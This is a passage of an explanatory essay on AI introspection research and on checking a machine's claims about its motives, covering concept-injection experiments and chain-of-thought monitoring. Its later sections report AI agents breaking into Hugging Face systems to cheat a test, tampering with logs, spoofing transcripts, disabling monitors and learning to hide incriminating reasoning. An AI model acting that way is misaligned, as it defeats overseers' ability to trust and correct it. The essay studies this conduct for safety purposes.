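They compared 21 open models on pairs of sentences that differed in one feature, only one of them grammatical. For sentences S₁ and S₂, they first measured which one the model was more likely to produce:

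direct preference = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

The researchers then asked the model which sentence was better English and measured how strongly it favoured each answer. If model A introspects, its answers should match its own direct preferences more closely than they match model B's, even when B is almost identical to A.

They found no such advantage. The more alike two models were, the better one model's answers matched the other's preferences, but a model's answers matched its own preferences no better than this similarity would predict. A second experiment, on which word should come next, had the same result. The models did well both when asked and when judged by their probabilities, so misunderstanding the questions doesn't explain the result. But the two methods agreed only weakly about which pairs were hard, scoring about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

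This is good evidence that asking a model about grammar doesn't reveal its own probabilities. It is weaker evidence that models can't introspect, because the questions were about English. A model that considered the rules of grammar instead of its own tendencies would have answered them properly. The models in this experiment also had no special training, whereas Binder and colleagues trained theirs for the task, so both results can be right.

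### Planting a concept

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tried a more direct method, which was to change something inside the model and see whether its reports changed. He sets four criteria for introspective awareness:

- The description must be accurate.
- It must be grounded, meaning that it depends causally on the state it describes. A different state would have led to a different description.
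- The influence must be internal. It doesn't count if the model works out its state by reading what it has already written.
- The model must have registered the state as a state of its own before describing it. Lindsey calls this a metacognitive representation.

Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to say "love", then ask what it is thinking about. It begins "I am thinking about", as anyone might, and the next word is "love". The sentence is accurate, grounded and internal, but it fails the last criterion because the model had only a tendency to produce a word. Lindsey instead asks the model whether it notices an unexpected thought, because a tendency to say "love" wouldn't by itself produce a "yes".

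He used a method called concept injection to plant a concept, such as bread, in the model. He recorded the model's internal activity when someone asked it to talk about bread, then subtracted the average activity for other words, which left a pattern that roughly stands for bread. He then told the model that he could inject thoughts into its mind, asked whether it detected one and what it was about, and added the pattern to its activity while it answered.

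Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials when Lindsey injected the pattern at the best strength and layer (layers are the successive stages of a network's calculation). A trial counted as a success if the model said it noticed a thought before naming the right concept. In 100 trials with no injection, the released versions of the Claude models never claimed to notice a thought. Opus 4.1 also kept correctly answering "no" to unrelated questions under injection, so the injection wasn't just making it agreeable.

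Many of the failures were odd. When "ocean" was planted, the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. When "amphitheaters" was planted in a later layer, the model began to deny detecting anything, wrote the word by accident, said this was strange and changed its answer. That fails the third criterion, because by then the model could read the word in its own output. If the injection was too strong, the model wrote only about the concept or produced gibberish.

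These rates make a "yes" much more informative than a "no". Suppose researchers plant a concept in 50 of 100 trials, and a model reports it in 10 of those 50 with no false alarms. Every "yes" is right, but the 90 "no" answers include the 40 trials where the model missed the concept, so 44% of them are wrong.

#### Whether it meant to say "bread"

Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on reasons. He asked the model for the word that came to mind when it read a certain sentence, but wrote the reply himself, for instance "bread". He then asked whether the model had meant to say that. Normally it apologised and called the word an accident. But if he planted the pattern for bread in the model's activity from before the reply, it often said it had meant the word. Planting the pattern for an unrelated word didn't have this effect, and neither did planting the one for bread after the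 reply.

So the model's answer about what it had intended depended partly on its earlier internal state, not just on whether the word suited the sentence. This meets the grounding requirement better than most chatbots' explanations do. But the model also made up a reason why bread had come to mind, much as people do when experimenters secretly swap the photograph they chose for another. The model could use its earlier activity to identify the word as its own without learning where the word came from.

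### What the model detects

Lindsey's results do not establish what a model is responding to when it answers "yes". Research in 2026 has mostly tried to answer that question, and some of it suggests that models detect much less than their answers imply.

Singh and colleagues begin with a different kind of experiment. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) measured a model's internal activity as it read sentences about everyday behaviour, and labelled each sentence according to the measurement. They then showed the model some labelled examples and had it predict the labels of new sentences. The model did well, and Ji-An and colleagues took this as a sign that it was monitoring its own activity.

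But the labels often followed something visible in the text, such as whether the conduct was wrong. When Singh and colleagues removed that connection by shuffling the moral labels used to set up the measurement, the model did hardly better than always choosing the most common label. For another set of labels, they trained simple classifiers on the words alone, without any of the network's processing, and these matched or beat the model.

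They did the same with an experiment on conflicting beliefs, in which a model that has learned that Paris is the capital of France is given text saying the capital is Rome, and must report how much weight it gives each answer internally. A classifier given only the words "France" and "Rome" did at least as well as the model. So a model could succeed at any of these tasks without access to anything private.

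Concept injection avoids this problem because nothing in the text changes. But Singh and colleagues point out that a planted concept also makes the model's state unusual, so a "yes" might mean only that something is odd. They added trials in which they planted nothing and instead wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept and related everything to it. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had detected real injections fairly well, often reported injected thoughts in these trials too.

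The models' answers might generously be counted as nearly right, since someone had introduced a thought through the text. Singh and colleagues therefore gave the models three answers to choose from: an intervention on the text, an intervention on their activity, or no intervention. Llama did about as well as chance, and Qwen tended to answer that there had been no intervention.

They conclude that such reports respond to irregularity in general. That fits the results, but the third option makes the failure harder to interpret. The instruction about the obsession was in the prompt, so anyone reading it could have identified those trials without introspecting. Models that miss them may just be bad at the task.

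#### Noticing without knowing what

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment on two very large open models with 821 concepts. At the most favourable layers, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 54% of coherent replies and Llama 3.1 405B in 32%, but neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, though there were only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

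When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The models seem to detect that something is unusual and then supply a common, concrete and pleasant word. If they had partly identified the concept, we would expect near misses, such as "sea" for "ocean".

Lederman and Mahowald found further signs that noticing and naming are separate. They replaced the model's "Ok" at the start of the conversation with the concept word, such as "Bread", so that the model appeared to have said it for no reason. This improved naming more than noticing at every layer. When they stopped the injection before the model began its reply, it named the concept much less often. So some of the correct answers in these experiments may have come from the injection making the model produce the word after it had already said "yes".

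They also tested how readily an injection makes a model say "yes" to questions like Lindsey's. At one of its best settings, Qwen said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to have injected thoughts more often than it gave either of these answers, so some effect remains, but some of those claims probably come from the same readiness to agree. At many other layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself.

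#### How the report comes about

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a network that produce such reports. They give the model ten labelled tokens and plant a concept at one of them or at none. The first token of the model's answer must be the label of the chosen token, or "none" if they planted nothing, which leaves less room for lucky phrasing to count as a correct answer.

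| Model | Right position, when they planted a concept | "None", when they planted nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. The researchers kept only the concepts that had worked best in earlier trials, so the rates for ordinary concepts are presumably lower. Performance also depended on trivial details. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, Llama reported a change in 87% of the trials where nothing had been changed.

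Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another, and two small groups of them affected the model's answers. "Gate" heads in the middle layers influence whether the model reports a change, and one or two "router" heads in a later layer help select the position. When the researchers replaced the gate heads' output with what it would have been without an injection, the model tended to answer "none", even though the router heads still carried the location. When they made the router heads attend to a different token, the model usually gave that token's position instead.

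According to Zou and colleagues, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found a similar arrangement by another method. Some features respond to the injection and suppress others that would produce the answer "no". Lederman and Mahowald also found traces of a default "no". Even when their models denied an injection, the middle layers had often raised the probability of "yes" relative to "no" at least tenfold, before the last layers reversed the change.

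The reports therefore depend on internal events, through a route that researchers can trace and interrupt. Whether to call this introspection is partly a matter of definition. Zou and colleagues count the detection of an internal change as introspection if the report meets Lindsey's second and third criteria and the change didn't directly produce the answer, as it did in the "love" example. Singh and colleagues require a state that represents the model's other states as such. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number gets too large. Such a rule could be perfectly reliable and still have no insight into itself.

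Either way, an alarm that shows where the disturbance is, but usually not what it is, would be of limited use to a nurse who asks robot D whether its reason was the person or the battery.

### Controlling an inner state

People can also direct their thoughts to some extent. Lindsey tested whether models can too by asking them to copy out a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums. The pattern for aquariums in their internal activity was stronger than when he told them not to think about aquariums, though it was usually present then too. Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as an instruction. In Opus 4.1 the pattern faded by the last layer, so it didn't affect what the model wrote.

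In this experiment, the prompt tells the model what to think about. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) removed that cue, using a method from brain research in which people learn to make a circle on a screen grow without knowing which brain activity controls it. The models had to try to raise a score over 50 turns, but they wrote the same fixed sentence on every turn, so they could not raise it by changing what they wrote. The score came from a probe that measured, for instance, how positive the model's internal activity was, but the models were not told this.

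In some comparisons, a model rewarded for positive activity ended up more positive than one rewarded for negative activity, but these effects were small and inconsistent across four models and three sets of sentences. In the sentiment test, measured positivity rose even when the scores were random. Aoki and colleagues suspect that earlier successes, including one by Ji-An and colleagues, came from letting models write new sentences. A model that writes something kind will have activity that looks kind, even if it controlled only its words.

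A model that can't control its own states might still know them. The courier can't decide to stop believing that a man is in front of her, but she can still say that she believes it.

### What training teaches models to say about themselves

Developers train assistants in how to talk about themselves, so an assistant's denial that it has some property may be no better grounded than a claim that it does. When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini to estimate its sampling temperature, it usually said, falsely, that it didn't have one.

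The best evidence comes from comparing models that share a first stage of training. Lindsey compared the released Claude models with versions that Anthropic had given different later training so that they would not refuse requests. Some of these versions claimed to notice injected thoughts when there were none, which the released models essentially never did. Some older released models were reluctant to take part, and their less reluctant versions did better. Models with only the first stage of training showed no ability to tell trials with an injected thought from trials without one. Later training therefore affects both how readily a model says "yes" and how well its answers match its internal state.

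*Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (DeTure, 2026) surveyed how often 115 models deny having preferences or experiences. Each model chose a creative writing prompt for its own enjoyment, responded to it, and then described what its thinking had been like. Models denied having preferences in 11.4% of 4,595 conversations, and 18.0% of the later reflections contained a denial. Rates varied widely between models. GPT-5.1 made such denials in 5% of its first answers and 85% of its reflections, while models in the Qwen 3.5 family did so in over 80% of both.

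DeTure attributes these denials to training and argues that it teaches models to misreport themselves. The differences between developers make training a plausible cause, but the survey doesn't test this. The charge of misreporting assumes that the denials are false. A model that picks a prompt when asked can produce a choice, but that doesn't show that it has a preference. The models that readily described the texture of their thinking may also have learned to do so, either from training or from the survey, which introduced the questions by citing research on introspection.

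### Knowing what moved a choice

Noticing a planted concept is a different ability from knowing which consideration influenced a choice. A model might detect that "person" was active in its network without being able to tell whether this influenced its decision to stop. It might also describe accurately how it weighs people against punctuality but fail every one of Lindsey's trials.

Lindsey and others describe an experiment on the second ability by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025), who trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to choose between options according to randomly generated weights that were never stated. Because the weights were random, the models couldn't have guessed them from common sense. They could still report roughly how much each factor counted, and training them to do so made their reports more accurate.

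Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated this with open models so that they could look inside. They trained the models to choose on behalf of 100 fictitious characters. One character is Gregor Samsa, who is shopping for a washing machine. Each option has five attributes, such as noise and price, and its value to him is

U = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + p₅s₅

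where p is the weight he gives an attribute and s is the option's position in that attribute's range, from 0 to 1. Suppose, with invented figures, that only noise and price matter to him, with weights of −3 and −1. A quiet but expensive machine with positions of 0.25 and 0.75 scores −1.5. A loud, cheap one with 0.75 and 0.25 scores −2.5, so he takes the quiet one. The model sees only which machine is right, over many such pairs.

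Atkinson and colleagues then started a fresh session, where the model couldn't see its earlier choices, and asked it for the weights Gregor would use. They compared its answers with the weights that best explained its choices. A correlation of 1 would mean that its report matched its choices perfectly, and 0 would mean that the two were unrelated.

Early in training, the choices of a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters already correlated 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports of the weights correlated only 0.25 with its choices. Later in training, the first correlation had risen to 0.92 and the second to 0.83, though nobody had trained the model to describe the weights. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose just as well, but their reports did not become accurate, and in two of them the reports tended to be the opposite of the truth.

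At the later stage, the information about preferences lay in earlier layers. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the parts of the network that put things into words could therefore use it. To test this, they took a 14-billion-parameter model that had failed to report accurately and trained only its first 10 to 20 layers. Its reports improved markedly.

In 32 pairs of models, they also compared the newly trained parameters that mattered for choosing with those that mattered for reporting. On a measure where identical patterns would score 1, the models with accurate reports averaged 0.34 and the others 0.08. If a report is grounded, we would expect it to share a basis with the choice, and researchers can check for that shared basis without knowing whether the report is true.

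This is probably the most encouraging evidence that a machine could state its reasons correctly because they are its reasons. But the preferences belonged to invented characters, and a model that learns what Gregor Samsa wants may be learning a fact about him rather than about itself. A clerk who has memorised her firm's lending rules uses the same memory to apply and recite them, and she needn't observe her own mind to do either. According to Singh and colleagues, Plunkett and colleagues likewise say that the reports in their own experiment may have drawn on stored self-knowledge rather than on monitoring of the decisions as they happened.

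Stored knowledge of this kind covers how a model generally chooses, so Robot D might learn to say correctly that it gives way to people and still be wrong about why it stopped this time. The evidence about particular decisions is less encouraging. Lindsey reports that Laine and colleagues (2024) gave models situations in which either of two rules could apply and asked which they would follow. All the models did only slightly better than chance. When asked how it had just added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku described a method it hadn't used.

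A direct test of robot D would have to separate what caused its action from what a reader would infer from its log. Suppose the log records both a person ahead and a nearly flat battery, either of which would be enough to make the robot stop. Researchers could suppress the model's internal feature for the person only while it chooses what to do, so that the battery causes the stop, and leave the log unchanged. Another model reading the log would have no reason to change its explanation, but robot D should now mention the battery if it knows why it stopped.

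## When to believe a machine about its own motives

At a press conference in Geneva on 7 July 2023, a reporter asked a humanoid robot named Ameca whether it intended to rebel against its creator, Will Jackson, who was sitting beside it. Fortune (2023) reports that Ameca rolled its eyes to one side and said, "I'm not sure why you would think that." Ameca added that Jackson had been "nothing but kind to me" and that it was "very happy with my current situation". The Korea Times (2023) prints the same words.

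Ameca was one of nine robots at the event, which a UN agency hosted. OODA Loop reports that some of the robots' answers were pre-programmed, and that one robot, Sophia, occasionally uses lines written by a team at Hanson Robotics. But Fortune reports that many of the nine had recently received generative AI upgrades. A language model probably composed Ameca's answer, though the robot's makers may have told the model what sort of character to play. Nobody could tell either of these things from the words alone.

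When the reporters asked Ameca whether it would rebel, it gave two considerations that would count against rebelling and left them to conclude that the answer was no. It would presumably have said much the same if it had been planning a rebellion.

### Taking someone's word and reading an instrument

When a patient tells her doctor that her headache began on Tuesday, he normally takes her word for it. He assumes that she knows and is sincere, and he can blame her if she made it up. But if her speech is slurred, he may suspect a stroke whatever she says. He is then treating her speech like a thermometer reading. He doesn't need her to be sincere, because doctors have established that slurring often accompanies strokes.

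We can believe a machine by taking its word or by reading it as we would an instrument. We can take its word only if it is sincere and answerable for what it says. Reading it as an instrument requires only a tested link between its words and what we want to know.

We have little reason to take today's machines at their word. Nobody has shown that robot D has beliefs it could be sincere about, and it has nothing to lose if a nurse catches it saying something false. We may have more reason to rely on its explanations the way we rely on an instrument's readings. We can already rely on robot C this way for the triggers its builders foresaw, and we could rely on robot D for any kind of explanation that engineers have checked against what caused its behavior. We can't rely on robots A and B this way, because their sentences don't depend on why they stopped.

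A robot's claims about its motives are much harder to test than its explanation of a single action. "I stopped because someone was in the way" concerns one event, and engineers can look for its cause. "I only want to help" implies something about what the robot would do in countless situations, most of which nobody has tested. Training adds another difficulty because raters can reward acceptable reasons over true ones, so a link that engineers establish between the robot's stated reasons and its behavior might not hold after the next round of training.

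*Adaptable robots, ethics, and trust* reports interviews in which people described both kinds of belief. One participant thought he might trust a robotic cloakroom more than a human attendant, because a robot wouldn't steal from his coat pockets. He said robots can only do "what they've been told to do", unless a designer put something malicious in. This reasoning is sensible for robots A and C, whose builders wrote every rule, but it is less reassuring for robot D, because nobody wrote the rules its model learned.

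Many other participants wanted identifiable people to be morally responsible for the technology, and some trusted those people rather than the machine. If a hospital manager tells a nurse that engineers have tested robot D's explanations and found them accurate, she can both take the manager's word and read the robot as an instrument. Machines probably can't support more trust than this at present.

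### What "I only want to help" is worth

Suppose a hospital has reason to think that 90% of robots like D are well-meaning. "Well-meaning" can mean having a stable tendency to help patients and staff, whether or not anyone is watching, so we can make sense of this claim without deciding whether robots have desires.

Suppose also that a well-meaning robot says "I only want to help" 99% of the time when someone asks about its motives, and that an ill-meaning one says it 95% of the time, because it gets more done if people think it harmless. (All these figures are invented.) The probability that a robot is well-meaning, given that it has said the sentence, is

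(0.90 × 0.99) / (0.90 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 0.891 / 0.986 ≈ 90.4%

So the sentence has raised the figure by less than half a percentage point, because nearly all well-meaning robots and nearly all ill-meaning ones say it.

Now suppose that engineers devise a check which well-meaning robots pass 99% of the time and ill-meaning ones only 20% of the time. For a robot that passes, the figure becomes

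(0.90 × 0.99) / (0.90 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.20) = 0.891 / 0.911 ≈ 97.8%

It may be easier to picture this as 1,000 robots, of which 900 are well-meaning:

| | Well-meaning | Ill-meaning | Share well-meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "I only want to help" | 891 | 95 | 90.4% |
| Pass the check | 891 | 20 | 97.8% |
| Fail the check | 9 | 80 | 10.1% |

Asking again hardly helps. When someone at the Geneva event questioned an answer by Grace, a healthcare robot, it replied "Yes, I am sure." Ten such reassurances would raise the hospital's figure only from 90% to about 93%, even if each were independent of the last. The real gain is much smaller, because whatever led the robot to say it was sure the first time will usually lead it to say so again.

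Two checks can share a weakness. A robot that passes two independent checks of this quality has a 99.5% probability of being well-meaning. But if the 20 ill-meaning robots passed the first check because they could tell it was a test, they may pass the second for the same reason, and the probability would then stay close to 97.8%.

The hospital's starting figure also matters a great deal. If it had started at 50%, the sentence would have brought it to 51% and the check to 83%. Nobody knows the true starting figure, because there is no record of how many robots are well-meaning. The 20% is hard to establish too, because engineers can measure it only on machines they know to be ill-meaning. They could deliberately train some machines to be ill-meaning, but those might be easier to catch than machines that became so by accident.

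### How people hear a machine's explanation

When a robot explains itself, people tend to interpret it much as they would interpret a person. In 2019, Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle analysed the wording people use to explain robots' behaviour. In *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, Thellman and de Graaf summarise this and related work as showing that people spontaneously use the same kinds of explanation for robots as for human beings. For example, they cite a mere cause for an accident, and beliefs and desires for a deliberate act.

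That doesn't mean people think robots have beliefs. *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots* (Datteri, 2025) points out that few studies have tried to find out whether people believe robots have minds, and that de Graaf and Malle's didn't explicitly aim to either.

Kopecka and Such (2025), in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, studied how people expect a household robot to explain its actions. Each of their 180 British participants saw a picture of one robot, either a Toyota machine with a gripper arm, the small humanoid Nao, or Nadine, which looks very like a woman. Participants then read about ten things the robot had done, such as recommending a café, and wrote the explanation they would expect from it.

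Most of the 1,800 explanations referred to mental capacities, even for the Toyota robot, and these references were more common for robots that looked more human. People mainly mentioned perceiving, wanting and thinking. They rarely mentioned feelings or choices, though one participant expected to hear that Nadine was "fed up of being inside".

The researchers used a generous standard for what counts as mental. They classed "The fridge was empty" as a reference to perception, because the robot would have to perceive the fridge, and "To keep the plant healthy" as a reference to desire. By this standard, robot C's "someone was in the way" would also count, although a short program could produce it. The study is therefore better evidence about how people expect robots to talk than about what people think is inside robots.

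How people interpret a robot can affect how they treat it. Thellman and de Graaf describe an experiment in which 155 people watched a video of a man trying to trick a robot called Pepper by moving a ball from one cup to another while the robot looked away. Nineteen percent of them explained what Pepper did next by saying that it believed the man was deceiving it. These people were less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot in a later bargaining task. Thellman and de Graaf doubt that robots have such beliefs about other minds.

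Even so, they recommend that robots explain their deliberate actions in terms of beliefs and desires, since listeners find this easiest to follow. This is good advice only when tests have linked a robot's explanations to its actions. If robot B followed it, more natural-sounding explanations would make people less likely to check the brake log.

### Dawkins and Claudia

It is especially easy to hear a machine as a person in a long conversation. In *If a machine can make jokes and write poetry*, the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins (2026) describes spending nearly two days talking to Claude. He showed it the novel he was writing, and its comments were so perceptive that he told it, "You may not know you are conscious, but you bloody well are!" He renamed it Claudia and came to see it as a friend. When he suspected that it might not be conscious, he kept this to himself for fear of hurting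 its feelings.

When Dawkins asked Claude what it was like to be Claude, it replied that it didn't know whether it had an inner life. He decided that it did, because of how well it conversed. He was treating conversational skill as a test for consciousness, but nobody has checked whether that test works, because nobody has a set of machines already known to be conscious or unconscious to try it on.

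Futurism's *The Claude Delusion* reports a later exchange in which Claudia stated a reason. Dawkins couldn't sleep one night and got up to say hello to Claudia, which said it was "glad" he couldn't sleep "because it meant you came back to me". He replied that this suggested it valued his friendship and missed him, but that it couldn't really miss him because Claudes don't exist between conversations.

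Dawkins was right that Claude couldn't have spent the evening missing him. But its stated reason for being glad, "because it meant you came back to me", could still be true, since a person who hasn't been waiting for a friend might still be pleased when he arrives. A better test would be to vary what Dawkins did. If he had slept soundly and come back after breakfast, Claude might well have said that it was glad he had slept. If it says it is glad whatever he does, the stated reason probably doesn't identify what produced the gladness, or whatever stands in for gladness in a language model.

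The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2026), in *Dawkins*, replied that the chatbot isn't conscious and is "just all talk". Ingram, in *Has Richard Dawkins lost his mind or has AI gained one?*, reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus mocked the article as "the Claude Delusion", after Dawkins's *The God Delusion*. Brown (2026), in *Viewpoint with Andrew Brown* (*Church Times*), recalls Daniel Dennett telling him in 2004 that people would eventually call computers conscious because "they're good company", and that philosophers would have to work hard to maintain the difference.

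Dawkins's own article contains a stronger objection. He asks what consciousness is for if an unconscious machine can be so competent, and one of his suggestions is that there may be both a conscious and an unconscious way of being competent. He wonders whether we could ever tell which way an alien species used. If we couldn't, Claude's competence doesn't show which way it uses either.

Even if Dawkins is right about consciousness, it wouldn't follow that we should believe Claude about its motives. The shoppers who denied that the position of the stockings had affected their choice were conscious, and they were wrong. Robot C reliably reports its foreseen triggers, though it is presumably unconscious.

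### Working out the motives of 1,200 agents

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Like robot D, each agent was a language model with a harness, but it worked on computers instead of in a corridor. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to a cybersecurity test. METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, then called for independent inquiries into the "motives" behind such incidents and into how training and deployment had produced them.

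In August, METR published its own inquiry into the attack, conducted with Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Ryan Greenblatt (2026) summarises the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents in supposedly separate environments had been using an unauthorised message board. They found a way to cheat on the test, ExploitGym, within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept their cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs.

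*The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, by noze, reports that investigators concluded the agents' main motive was to understand how the scoring program worked. The motive matters for preventing another attack. If a company thought the agents wanted to steal the solutions, it might store the solutions more securely, but agents mainly interested in the scorer would still have a reason to break in.

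The agents' written reasoning and their messages to one another are better evidence of motive than an answer to a reporter's question. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 agents took part in the attack. They couldn't have worked together for days if most of those messages had misdescribed what they were doing. Ameca wasn't coordinating with anyone when it answered the reporter, so a false answer would have caused it no problems.

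However, noze also reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. Even a small share of fakes can mislead investigators, because a person or agent with something to hide will tend to fake the transcripts that matter most to the investigation. Investigators therefore have to compare the transcripts with records that the agents could not alter.

One agent decided not to take part. The LessWrong page for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* includes a passage of its reasoning, in which it concluded that another agent had probably uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face. The agent's conduct matches its reasoning, which is a good sign. Researchers could test whether its suspicion was why it declined by giving the same model the same situation with harmless datasets and seeing whether it took part.

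#### Why the written reasoning is still useful

Experiments have shown that a chain of thought often leaves out what influenced the answer, but models depend on it more when a task is difficult. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the most advanced models relied on reasoning in ordinary language for hard tasks, so monitoring that reasoning is likely to work. The monitoring systems companies were using had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but they varied in quality, and agents could disable or fool some of them.

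The same arithmetic shows how an imperfect text can help. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an ill-meaning robot writes something incriminating in 60% of its runs and a well-meaning one in 1%. Then 60 of the hospital's 100 ill-meaning robots and 9 of its 900 well-meaning ones will write something incriminating, so 87% of the robots that do are ill-meaning. Of the 931 that write nothing incriminating, 95.7% are well-meaning, only modestly more than the original 90%. So a monitor that finds a plan to do harm has good reason to act, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that a robot means well.

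This works only as long as machines with bad intentions keep writing down their plans, and the model that OpenAI penalised for doing so learned to stop. If training cut the 60% to 1%, the text would look much better but be useless as a warning.

The progress report also suggests which motives to look for. METR found that agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions on hard tasks in order to complete them or appear to. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power. So the reporter in Geneva might have learned more by asking whether the robot wanted to look as if it had done its job than by asking about rebellion. A robot with that motive could still say "I only want to help" and sound convincing.

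### Checks on a claim about motives

Suppose robot D takes a long route round Ward 4 at night instead of going through it, and says it wants to let the patients sleep. An engineer suspects it is really avoiding a rough patch of floor in the ward that drains its battery.

She can test this by changing the circumstances. If the patients are the reason, D should go straight through when the ward is empty, even though the floor is still rough. If the floor is the reason, D should go straight through once the floor has been repaired, even if the patients are asleep. She needs to try both changes, because D might have both reasons, or it might have gone the long way from habit.

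The test is informative only if D can do otherwise. *Responsible (use of) AI* describes a hypothetical rescue robot that tells a victim it wants to help and then drives past because its program doesn't allow it to leave its route. It also describes research by Lyons and colleagues in which a robot's stated good intentions had the most benefit when the robot also had the most freedom to act on them. This finding concerns how people respond to a robot, and they could respond warmly to one whose stated intentions were false. But freedom also matters for the evidence, because if the long route were the only one on D's map, taking it would show nothing about what D wanted.

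D might also behave differently when it can tell that someone is testing it. The engineer should therefore run some of her tests during ordinary shifts, with nothing in D's context to show that they are tests. This is difficult because even an empty ward at three in the morning may look like a test.

She can also look inside the model. If she finds a feature that represents sleeping patients and suppresses it while D is choosing its route, D should be more willing to go through the ward. D can't pass this test just by saying the right thing. But researchers have no complete theory of which inner states amount to goals, so the result would show that the patients' sleep influenced the choice without showing that D wanted them to sleep. And if developers trained D until its inner measurements looked good, those measurements could become as uninformative as a chain of thought trained to look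 innocent.

The rest of D's conduct is also evidence of its motives. A robot that wants patients to sleep should also, without being asked, turn down its speaker at night and slow down over noisy door sills. This evidence is strongest when the robot gives something up. If D's training rewards fast deliveries and it still takes the long way round, it is harder to explain the detour as a way of scoring well. The hospital should keep these records on equipment that D can't write to, given what happened to the logs and transcripts in the Hugging Face case.

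Finally, someone has to be responsible for the checks. The nurse on Ward 4 can't run any of them herself, so she depends on the hospital to run them, report the results honestly and put things right if D wakes her patients. This responsibility doesn't improve D's motives, but it gives people with access to the robot a reason to find out what those motives are.

It also helps if the people who check a machine don't depend on its maker for what they may see and publish. On the LessWrong page about the Hugging Face inquiry, a reader criticised OpenAI for setting very restrictive terms of access while taking credit for an independent investigation. He wanted outside investigators to have the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has after an accident, by law if companies won't grant it. He objected to the terms, not the investigators' findings, which may well be right. But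 if the hospital lets D's manufacturer decide which nights' records an inspector can read, the nurse has to trust the manufacturer about the other nights.
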